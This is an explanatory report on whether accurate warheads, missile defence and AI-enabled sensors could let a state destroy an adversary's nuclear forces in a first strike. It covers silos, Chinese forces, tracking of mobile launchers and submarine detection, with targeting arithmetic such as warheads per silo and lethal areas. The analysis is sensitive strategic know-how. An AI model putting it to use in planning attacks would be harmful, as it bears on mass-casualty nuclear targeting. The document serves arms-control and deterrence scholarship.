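If one warhead in five fails, an attacker can improve the odds by firing more at each silo. But for decades planners could use at most two, because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed, a problem called fratricide. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's heat, radiation and blast. An explosion near the ground also throws up vaporized soil, which solidifies within six to eight seconds into a cloud of particles. Hitting even small particles at high speed can destroy a warhead, and the cloud takes about 20 minutes to settle.

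Greater accuracy removes most of this problem. When warheads often missed, a near miss could leave the silo intact under a cloud that shielded it from the next shot. If every working warhead hits, the cloud forms only over silos that are already destroyed. A warhead that fails to explode makes no cloud, so another can follow it. This reasoning works best for the submarine missiles, because by the 2017 article's figures about 6 percent of Minuteman warheads would still explode too far away to destroy the silo.

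Accurate weapons can also have much smaller yields. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, so if the CEP is halved, a warhead with one-eighth the yield has the same chance of destroying its target. Press estimates that warheads with about one sixty-fourth of the Cold War yield could now be equally effective against hard targets. That reduction seems too large given Press's own figures, in which the effective miss distance fell from 183 metres to about 60 once the new fuze is counted. A threefold improvement still allows a very large reduction, to about one twenty-eighth of the yield.

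During the Cold War, destroying a silo usually meant exploding a warhead close to the ground, which produced heavy radioactive fallout. A sufficiently accurate warhead can destroy a silo by exploding high enough to create little fallout. Lieber and Press worry that a leader who expects fewer civilian deaths may be more willing to consider a first strike.

Conventional weapons would lower that barrier further. According to Ludvik, leaders who considered attacking a nuclear arsenal in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons. But these weapons are less certain to work against hardened targets. Lieber and Press point out in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that even the GBU-57, a huge American bomb designed to penetrate bunkers, has the explosive power of only three to five tons of TNT. The least powerful US nuclear weapon has the power of about 300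 tons. A conventional bomb therefore has to hit a silo directly, and jamming, air defences or bad weather can make it miss. Its small blast also leaves little room for error if a mobile target has moved since it was last seen.

### From one silo to a whole force

As with the 20 mobile launchers in the earlier example, an attacker can be likely to destroy any given silo but unlikely to destroy all of them. The table shows an attack on 100 silos in which each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, independent of the others.

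| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Chance of destroying each silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 200 | 96% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 300 | 99.2% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 400 | 99.84% | 0.16 | 85% |

With the Belfer Center's more favourable figure of 90 percent per warhead, two warheads would have a 99 percent chance of destroying each silo. In a force of 100 silos, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 37 percent. For 200 silos the chance would fall to 13 percent, although the brief describes an arsenal of that size as one that a plausible strike could eliminate.

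The same arithmetic applies to Russia. In 2017 Kristensen and colleagues calculated that the United States could aim two W76s at each of Russia's 136 occupied silos and use only about half of the W76s it had deployed. If each warhead had their estimated 86 percent chance of destroying its silo, about three silos would survive. If one warhead in five also failed, about 13 would survive. Some Russian missiles carry several warheads.

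These calculations also assume that failures are independent, which is as unrealistic for silos as for mobile launchers. If a missile's rocket fails, all its warheads are lost. Planners can limit the effect of such a failure by aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo, but this doesn't help if every fuze has the same design fault or the target list contains an error.

The average number of surviving silos doesn't show how likely an attack is to destroy every silo or how badly it could fail. Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 silos and a 5 percent chance that a hidden flaw leaves 80 of them intact. On average four silos survive, as in the second row of the table. But the chance of complete success has risen from under 2 percent to 95 percent, and the attacker now has a one-in-20 chance of facing 80 missiles.

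Bad intelligence is the hardest shared error to correct with more weapons. If the defender has secretly moved five missiles out of their silos, firing three or four warheads at each silo still won't destroy those missiles. The attacker can measure reliability and CEP in missile tests, but can't rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal.

Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept their argument about silos but dispute how much it matters. In an exchange of letters published by the American Physical Society in 2018, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT called the technical point credible. They objected that only the United States and Russia kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos, and that both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. In the same exchange, the physicist Alvin Saperstein argued that submarines would survive any attack and retaliate.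 *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) likewise found no valid technical basis for the claim that American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that many countries also rely on hardened aircraft shelters, bunkers and command posts, which accurate weapons also threaten. China has since built hundreds of silos, so the calculation applies to more of the world's missiles than it did in 2018.

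In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled an American first strike on Russia and concluded that it could destroy the whole Russian arsenal, despite its size. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, notes that they wrote more cautiously a decade later. He suggests one possible reason is that Russia had begun keeping a larger share of its missile submarines at sea and its mobile missiles in the field. He also warns that publicizing such calculations feeds the fears of worst-case analysts in Russia and China.

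### Missile defence as the last stage

A disarming strike can succeed without destroying every weapon if missile defences can stop the rest. Press thinks this has become a real possibility for the first time. New radars on US warships are 35 times more sensitive than older ones, so each ship can protect a much larger area. Longer-range radars also let defenders fire at a missile, check the result and fire again only if the first shot missed, which saves interceptors.

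The number of surviving warheads then matters a great deal. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors that each have a 55 percent chance of success. If four warheads survived a first strike, the defenders could fire 11 interceptors at each, and almost certainly none would get through. If 30 survived, most would face only one interceptor, and about ten would reach their targets.

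This calculation no longer holds if the attacker uses decoys. Suppose the four warheads arrive with 40 decoys that the defenders can't distinguish from them. The defenders then have only one interceptor for each object, and on average almost two warheads get through. Kristensen and colleagues consider this problem so severe that they call the capability of one naval interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, "negligible" for all practical purposes. Failing to recognize a decoy is also a shared error, since whatever fools one interceptor will probably fool the rest.

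The blogger expects AI to make interceptors cheap enough to deploy thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space, but this is speculation about the 2030s. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the overall contest between nuclear forces and the systems meant to defeat them. It introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, which together suggest that the United States has "poor and declining" prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation.

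### China's missiles

China is the most instructive case because its force is growing fast from a small base. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case. Wu concluded that China had set itself a very low standard for effective deterrence, as the optimists about deterrence would recommend.

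The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later applied Wu's model to China's present force and to a larger one in 2035. Its paper *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates that no Chinese silo would be expected to survive an American attack today. Even if China fills its new silo fields over the next decade with missiles that already carry their warheads, only two or three are expected to survive.

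China plans about 350 new silos, and destroying all but two or three of them would take a very large attack. The attacker would need a success rate of roughly 99.2 percent per silo. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, that means three warheads per silo, or 1,050 in all. Kristensen and colleagues counted about 890 warheads on all deployed US submarine missiles in 2017. That is enough for two per silo, which would leave about 14 silos intact.

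Mobile launchers are more likely to survive, but only if they have left their bases, and few would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. CSIS estimates that at most 22 launchers from a force on high alert in the 2030s would remain, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These 425-kiloton warheads could devastate American cities, but advocates of missile defence believe future systems should be able to stop an attack of that size.

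The estimates depend on several assumptions. CSIS took the accuracy of US warheads and the hardness of Chinese silos from earlier studies, and the chances of detecting mobile launchers from Wu. It assumed that by 2035 every mobile missile brigade now deployed or in development would have its full set of launchers, that the launchers would move to underground sites in a crisis, and that American surveillance would keep improving. It also assumed that China wouldn't fire its silo missiles before the attack landed. That assumption would be weaker if China had a better warning system than the three early-warning satellites CSIS counted. CSIS left out submarines because it expected US and allied forces to confine them to waters from which their missiles couldn't reach most of the United States.

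In its main 2035 case, CSIS assumes that half of China's silo missiles carry warheads in peacetime. That would be a large change, because China is now thought to store nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). If China were attacked by surprise under current conditions, very few of its missiles might be ready to fire, but the attacker would also have to destroy the stored warheads or keep China from fitting them to surviving missiles.

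CSIS still calls it dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage. If the United States held half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use too many of the remaining warheads. Conventional cruise missiles would have to fill the gap, but these missiles lack the range to reach the silo fields deep inside China, and US forces might already have used many of them in the war. Aircraft and drones could wait overhead for a mobile launcher to appear only if the United States controlled the air, which it couldn't count on.

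Scholars had already disagreed about whether the United States could keep such an advantage over China. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that preserving the ability to destroy China's force was technologically infeasible. Green and Long replied that it was "far more technically plausible" than Glaser and Fetter claimed, even in a long arms race. They disagreed mainly about whether countermeasures could defeat the surveillance systems used to hunt mobile missiles. The CSIS estimate of 22 surviving launchers depends on the same question, since a modest change in the chance of detecting each launcher could substantially raise or lower the number that survive.

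## Can AI-enabled sensors track missile launchers that move on land?

Tracking a mobile launcher is much harder than detecting it once, because it requires knowing where the launcher is from the moment it is detected until a weapon arrives. A satellite image may show a launcher at a road junction, but not which way it went next. A nuclear missile fired as soon as the image was taken would still take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024).

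An attacker only has to detect the launchers while they are in their garages, but has to track them once they are on the road. Fetter and Sankaran worry that satellites able to spot crews preparing to leave could tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers scatter.

### How quickly a launcher gets lost

Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and nobody sees it for 30 minutes. It could have gone 20 kilometres in any direction, so it is somewhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, the circle is as large as 16 of those lethal areas. After only 10 minutes, the circle covers about 140 square kilometres, or roughly two lethal areas. The general rule is

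number of lethal areas = (speed × time unseen / lethal radius)²

Tripling the time the truck goes unseen therefore multiplies the number of warheads needed by nine. On a single road with no turn-offs, the truck can only be ahead of or behind where it was last seen, and each warhead covers 10 kilometres of road, so the number needed grows only in proportion to the time.

| Time unseen | Possible distance | Area on open ground | Lethal areas on open ground | Warheads for a single road |
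|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 2 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 13 km | 560 km² | 7 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,250 km² | 16 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,000 km² | 64 | 8 |

An attack on open ground would need more warheads than the table suggests, because circles can't cover an area without overlapping. Covering the 10-minute circle takes four warheads, and the 30-minute circle takes at least 20.

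The time unseen lasts until the warhead arrives, so it includes the missile's flight. If a satellite sees the truck just as the missile leaves and the flight takes 20 minutes, the truck could be anywhere in seven lethal areas. If the last sighting was already 10 minutes old, it could be anywhere in 16. Retargeting the missiles also takes time. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, cite a 1988 analysis which found that better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The US Air Force introduced such improvements in the 1990s.

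Terrain often helps the attacker. The Soviet SS-25 mobile missile weighed more than 100 tons, and Long and Green point out that only certain roads and areas could support its weight. If such a vehicle leaves the road and slows to 10 kilometres an hour, it travels only 5 kilometres in half an hour, and one warhead could cover the whole area it might have reached. But a dense road network helps the defender because every junction adds places to search.

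Fetter and Sankaran give higher figures than the table. They estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can reach other roads or drive off them. If the lethal radius were 2.5 kilometres instead of 5, the attacker would need twice as many warheads on a single road and four times as many on open ground. At 16 warheads per launcher, attacking even a force of 20 launchers would take 320 warheads.

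An attacker could avoid the need for such a barrage by sending the missile new directions in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missiles also release their warheads about 10 minutes after launch, and the warheads can't manoeuvre after that. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker using satellite tracks to target mobile launchers would need either a very large force or new long-range missiles.

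Short gaps in satellite coverage can add up. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* points out that satellite orbits are predictable, so crews can work out when no satellite is overhead and move only then. A crew that drives for 10 minutes in each of three gaps, and hides in between, has driven unseen for 30 minutes. The truck could again be anywhere in 1,250 square kilometres, even though satellites covered the area for most of the day. The attacker can narrow the search by ruling out roads where a sensor would have detected the truck but recorded nothing.

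### What each sensor sees and misses

Optical satellites take the clearest pictures. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a place about six times a day, in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. But optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide for only about 30 percent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that optical satellites could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. An attacker using only these satellites could therefore rarely check a whole force at once.

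Synthetic aperture radar can make images day and night, even through cloud. The satellite sends out radar pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It covers less ground when it takes more detailed images. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) calculated that nine large satellites could image about 600,000 square kilometres around North Korea each day at a resolution of 1 metre, but only about 5,500 square kilometres at 10 centimetres. A 20-metre launcher is about 20 pixels long in the coarser image, which may not be enough to distinguish it from a lorry.

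Moving-target radar detects motion from the slight change it causes in an echo's frequency. Seen from a satellite, the ground moves at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, so the radar has to pick out a truck moving only a few kilometres an hour faster or slower than that. The Congressional Budget Office found that satellites with 40-square-metre antennas would struggle to detect anything slower than about 32 kilometres an hour unless their software worked almost perfectly. The radar also can't detect a truck driving at right angles to its line of sight. It loses any truck that stops, so a driver can pull over and force the system to find the truck again with imaging radar.

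A truck driving at 18 kilometres an hour is hard for the radar to pick out, but in 30 minutes it can reach only about 250 square kilometres, a fifth of the area it could reach at 40 kilometres an hour.

Drones can watch a truck continuously for hours, but they have to get close to it. Long and Green thought the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, could follow launchers in countries with limited air defences, such as North Korea, Pakistan and Iran, where an RQ-170 crashed in 2011. They thought careful routing might also get it into western and central China, though not through the dense defences near the coast.

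Intercepted signals can reveal a launcher that cameras and radar have missed. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, and all of their crews might use radios. If several satellites pick up the same transmission, analysts can locate its source, but only to within several kilometres. A decoded message can give a much more precise location, for example if a crew reports reaching a numbered site and analysts have learned where that site is. A crew that stays silent or uses buried telephone lines sends no radio signals to intercept, but it is also harder to command.

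Ground sensors detect vibration, sound or magnetic fields from passing vehicles, in any weather. Some are small enough to disguise as rocks. They cover only the roads where someone has planted them, and planting them usually requires sending agents, soldiers or aircraft into hostile territory. A beacon hidden on the launcher would largely solve the tracking problem. Long and Green thought it was unclear to what extent US intelligence could hide beacons on launchers, but did not rule it out.

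### What AI adds

When software searches images for launchers, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because ordinary lorries are so common. Suppose a set of images contains 50 launchers and 100,000 lorries. A program that recognizes 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags one lorry in 1,000 would report 45 launchers and 100 lorries. Lack of training data makes such errors more likely. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) responds to Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson's argument that there are few pictures of nuclear launchers for training a program. He replies that intelligence agencies collect pictures the public never sees, and that human analysts can check what the program finds.

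A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If it clears 98 percent of the wrongly flagged lorries and confirms 90 percent of the launchers, two false alarms and about 40 launchers remain. But the extra check loses another five launchers, which matters to an attacker who has to find them all. It works this well only if the sensors make different mistakes.

AI can also use what one sensor finds to direct another, which analysts call cueing. For example, a radio signal might prompt a wide radar image, which might then prompt a close-up. The nine radar satellites in the 2007 study could examine less than 1 percent of their daily area at the finest resolution, so software that picked the right 1 percent would make them much more useful. But cueing can't help when no suitable satellite is overhead, so The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, overstates what is possible when it claims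 that radar and optical satellites combined with AI can provide constant, almost real-time surveillance of the whole world. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that seeing a typical place 90 percent of the time at 1-metre resolution would take about 150 large radar satellites.

Software may matter most in distinguishing slow trucks from the ground behind them. In the same study, constellations of 5 to 21 satellites with 40-square-metre antennas could detect a truck moving at 18 kilometres an hour only 1 to 7 percent of the time under cautious assumptions about signal processing. With software at its theoretical limit, the same constellations could detect it 17 to 64 percent of the time.

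Software that has learned a missile unit's routine can also narrow the search. Press argues that persistent observation gives analysts a stream of data instead of snapshots, and that finding faint patterns in such data is what machine learning does best. In the 30-minute example, if software had learned that crews always drive to one of four hiding places, the attacker would need four warheads instead of at least 20. But crews can choose their hiding places at random or save some for wartime, and the software would then direct the attack to the wrong places.

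### MacDonald's simulation

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, examines how many radar satellites an attacker would need to track mobile launchers, what the system would cost and how a defender could defeat it. MacDonald reviewed what each type of radar can do and identified the tasks that tracking requires. He then designed sets of satellites and ran many randomized simulations to estimate how often they would detect launchers. He used another model to calculate how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher would grow, and a third to plan the attack by fitting the lethal areas of warheads together like tiles. Finally, he modeled attacks on a peer of the attacker and on a weaker adversary, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

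MacDonald found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that defenders could defeat the system with countermeasures that are cheap or that they already have. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

The cost is plausible. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 satellites would cost $66 billion to $94 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars. If the research costs in that estimate stay fixed and everything else scales up to 50 satellites, the total is about $140 billion to $200 billion in 2007 dollars, and higher in today's dollars.

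Even 50 satellites would probably leave gaps. The Congressional Budget Office fitted a formula to its results for 1-metre images, in which the share of time that *n* satellites can see a typical place is 1 − e^(−0.0158*n*). For 50 satellites, that is about 55 percent. MacDonald's satellites and orbits may have been better than the ones the office modelled. An attacker also does not need an unbroken view if the gaps are short enough that its warheads can cover the area a launcher could reach in that time.

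The finding about countermeasures matters more than the cost, since a rich country might pay a few hundred billion dollars for a system that worked. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, went further and argued that simple operating habits can already keep mobile missiles survivable. He thinks other scholars underestimate how hard tracking is because they assume that crews will operate their launchers badly. His own conclusion depends on crews being well practiced and disciplined.

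### What cheaper satellites change

Launch prices have fallen sharply, but this has little effect on MacDonald's estimate. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. At those prices, launching 50 satellites of five tonnes each would cost about $16 billion on the Shuttle but less than $400 million on the Falcon Heavy. The Falcon Heavy was already flying when MacDonald wrote. SpaceX's larger Starship might lower the price to $500 a kilogram, but that would save only another $250 million.

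Individual radar satellites have also become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE makes 85-kilogram radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each additional satellite in the 2007 study. But each small satellite can survey only about one-hundredth as much ground, so an attacker would need about 100 of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, to match one large satellite. The saving for a given area is therefore at most about half.

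If MacDonald's 50 satellites were like those in the 2007 study, matching them would take about 5,000 small satellites. Replacing each small satellite after 10 years would bring the 20-year cost to between $50 billion and $100 billion, excluding ground stations, computing and staff. That is well below MacDonald's total, but the programme would still be enormous.

With thousands of small satellites in orbit, at least one would nearly always be overhead, so launcher crews would have few gaps in which to move. Small satellites would also suit an attacker who knew which roads to watch and did not need to search a whole country. Their small antennas, however, make slow trucks harder to detect. This problem may be less severe than the 2007 study implied, because Canada's RADARSAT-2, with a 20-square-metre antenna, has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

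The US military is moving towards tracking ground vehicles from orbit. In August 2025, Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt of the US Space Force said the service planned to launch its first satellites for this purpose over the following year (Albon 2025, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*). The service has also set up its first operational unit dedicated to tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. Schiess, the nominee to lead the Space Force, ranked such satellites among the top priorities for deterrence (Wolfe 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*).

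Known spending is far below MacDonald's estimate. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts* describes three recent contracts that total $615 million, and they are for tracking aircraft, which move much faster than trucks. The Space Force spent almost $124 million on commercial satellite data and services from 2023 to 2025, according to Albon's *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (2026). These sums leave out secret programmes, so we can't tell from them how much the United States spends on hunting launchers. China is also expanding its use of satellites for military surveillance and targeting, and by 2024 it had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of this effort.

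### Judging the sensors together

Press thinks it is a mistake to study each technology separately. In his view, arms control advocates tend to examine the first version of a new sensor by itself and conclude that it won't work. The United States hunted Soviet submarines with many sensors at once, placed at key points after years of watching how the submarines operated. Press thinks it is probably doing something similar with mobile launchers in several regions today. Each time a rival sends its launchers out on patrol, American forces can practise following them.

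Long and Green describe how the United States began applying this approach to launchers on land. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. The administration wanted the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. A task force gathered intelligence, and engineers worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers. The government cancelled the drone when the Cold War ended, but Long and Green regard the RQ-170 as its descendant.

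Long and Green also describe the Real Time Regional Gateway, which the United States developed during the Iraq war to locate insurgents from their phone calls. It combined signals collected by ground antennas, aircraft and satellites, and they think it would work equally well against missile units. They argue that the failed hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 is a poor guide, partly because the United States had not mapped the launch sites and hiding places beforehand.

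Combining sensors could greatly reduce the number of satellites an attacker needs. If a ground sensor beside a base shows which road a launcher took, the satellites have to watch only that road, so the last column of the table above applies instead of the much larger numbers for open ground. MacDonald's figure of 50 satellites is for tracking by space-based radar alone, without help from spies, drones or radio intercepts.

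The Stanton Foundation proposal replies that only radar satellites can watch wide areas at night and under cloud, so a defender who jams or deceives them could defeat the whole system. But radio receivers also work over wide areas in the dark, so this reply is convincing only if the launcher crews stay off the radio. Long and Green doubt that nuclear missile crews can stay silent for long, because leaders want to keep control of the weapons and need to be able to order their use quickly.

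The two sides also disagree about how long tracking must last. The Stanton proposal argues that an attacker must follow the entire force for days or weeks, because some launchers will be hidden when leaders decide whether to strike. Kallenborn thinks a brief window may be enough. Suppose an attacker knows the position of each launcher 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 20 launchers, it would know every position at once for about three hours a day. With 60, that falls to less than three minutes a day, and the attacker would still have to recognize the moment and act before it passed. But a broken code or a storm would affect many launchers at once, so the real odds could be better or worse.

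### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check much of the sceptics' case, because the physics of radar, the orbits of commercial satellites and the speed of a truck are well known. But they can't check how disciplined Russian, Chinese or North Korean crews are, or whether cheap jammers would defeat a secret military radar. Good countermeasures may also be hard to use. The Stanton Foundation proposal acknowledges that during the Cold War, navies knew how to make submarines quieter but had trouble doing it, which left the submarines vulnerable for a long time.

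The evidence for successful tracking is more indirect. Long and Green note that a declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on the hunt for mobile missiles, but censors removed all the text. They also quote a Russian officer who wrote that radio intercepts had revealed the positions of Soviet missile trains, but his source was the Western press. These clues show that the United States tried hard and suggest it had some success, but not that it ever tracked the whole Soviet mobile force. Even meeting the official goal of destroying 50 to 75 percent of the launchers would have left up to half able to fire. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

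Secrecy also creates doubt within governments. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not rehearse all its countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker can't be sure that software trained on peacetime data will work in a war. The defender may not know that the attacker has broken its codes or mapped its hiding places.

Public evidence makes it doubtful that anyone could track a large, well-run force of mobile launchers across Russia or China for weeks. Launchers are at greater risk of being tracked in a small country with weak air defences. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that 21 large radar satellites could get into position to image a given spot in North Korea in about four minutes on average. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 3 kilometres in that time, and drones might be able to watch it between satellite passes.

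## Can AI-enabled sensors find ballistic missile submarines?

Seawater blocks most of the sensors that can find a missile truck. Radar barely penetrates the surface, and lasers reach only about 200 metres down, so a ballistic missile submarine can stay hidden for a whole patrol. Finabel (2026), a body run by European army commanders, calls the near invulnerability of these submarines a pillar of strategic stability. Their main weakness is noise, because sound travels a long way in water.

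### How sonar works

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller with underwater microphones called hydrophones. It doesn't reveal the searcher, but a single sensor gives only the direction of a sound, so the searching crew has to manoeuvre and compare bearings to estimate the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives them time to leave.

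Engineers predict whether passive sonar will work with the sonar equation. Its terms are in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power:

detection margin = submarine's noise − loss on the way − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

Array gain is the benefit of using many hydrophones together to shut out noise from other directions. The threshold is how far a signal must stand out before the operator or software reports it. The sonar detects the submarine when the margin is above zero.

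If sound spreads evenly in all directions, it weakens by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Making a submarine 6 decibels quieter therefore halves the range at which sonar can detect it, and making it 20 decibels quieter cuts the range to a tenth. Software that can recognize signals with half the power adds 3 decibels of sensitivity, which extends the range by about 40 percent.

Natural variation can be much larger than that. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. He also cites a Chinese study that estimated how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage into the Pacific:

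| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. Covering it against slow submarines would take a line of only two seabed arrays in the best conditions, but 25 in the worst.

### Searching an ocean

Suppose a navy searches with 1,000 underwater drones that travel at 5 kilometres an hour. If each drone can detect a submarine up to 1 kilometre away on either side, it sweeps a strip 2 kilometres wide and covers 240 square kilometres a day, so all the drones together cover 240,000 square kilometres a day.

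Sweeping an area once doesn't guarantee success, because the submarine may move into water that the drones have already checked. For a random search,

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−area swept / patrol area)

Reaching a 95 percent chance of finding a submarine takes about three times as long as a single complete sweep. The table compares a patrol area of 1 million square kilometres, such as a protected sea near home, with 20 million square kilometres of open ocean.

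| Detection range | Area swept per day | Time for a 95% chance, 1 million km² | Time for a 95% chance, 20 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 240,000 km² | 12 days | 250 days |
| 5 km | 1.2 million km² | 2.5 days | 50 days |

The times might be about half as long if the submarine moves at 9 kilometres an hour, since it will run into more drones. But a drone moving at 5 kilometres an hour can't follow it. A day after the drone loses contact, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of almost 150,000 square kilometres.

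False alarms make the search harder. Stefanick notes that a large search can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, one error in 10,000 would give a navy 2,400 false alarms a day. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would leave 24, but the software would have to ignore fainter signals, so the detection range would shrink. Theoretical work that Stefanick cites shows that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its target even with unlimited computing power.

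### What the United States achieved in the Cold War

The US Navy used geography to avoid searching whole oceans for Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so boats from the main bases in the north-west had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The navy listened for them with a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest and stay in it, so SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away.

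SOSUS gave only a rough position, which attack submarines and aircraft used to find a Soviet submarine. An attack submarine could then follow it, sometimes for its entire patrol. Long and Green note that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines in these "bastions", which were too shallow for the deep sound channel. American submarines responded by waiting outside Soviet ports and following submarines as they left. The U.S. Navy also built ships that towed long hydrophone arrays, developed temporary seabed arrays, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

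Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". His account is strong evidence that the navy was confident, but it is one commander's recollection, and most of the relevant signals intelligence records are still secret. Long and Green conclude more cautiously that many in the navy believed they could target a substantial part of the Soviet missile submarine force.

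Soviet leaders learned something of the danger from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Owen Coté, a historian of submarine warfare whom Long and Green cite, thinks Soviet behaviour shows that they took the threat seriously. Yet according to Press, they were often unsure which side had the advantage at sea. Both could be right, since spies could reveal American methods without revealing which Soviet submarines the Americans were trailing at a given time.

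Press calls this the "fail-deadly" quality of submarines. A country can count the accurate warheads that threaten its silos, but a submarine crew can't tell whether a quiet pursuer is following it. A breakthrough in tracking could therefore make a country's safest weapons its most vulnerable without any visible sign. Quiet submarines can come very close without either crew noticing, as the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* did before they collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

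### AI, drones and new sensors

**AI on sonar data.** Australia, Britain and the United States already use AI to piece together acoustic clues in their hunt for Chinese submarines, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024). Sanchez's *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (2026) compared AI with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He expects the gains to be gradual.

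Public estimates don't show how many decibels of detection gain AI provides against a real missile submarine, or at what false-alarm rate. If the gain were 3 decibels, the detection range would grow from 5 kilometres to about 7, and a navy would need about 30 percent fewer drones for the same search. Making the submarine 3 decibels quieter would cancel the gain. Stefanick thinks better processing is unlikely to make up for the long decline in submarine noise. AI might help more by learning where submarines usually patrol, as it could with trucks, because that would shrink the search area.

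**Drones.** The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones that find and follow missile submarines. The search table shows why the number of drones matters, but following a submarine also requires speed and endurance. Russia's Surrogat-V, a large underwater drone, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. A missile submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in less than a week, but patrols can last for months.

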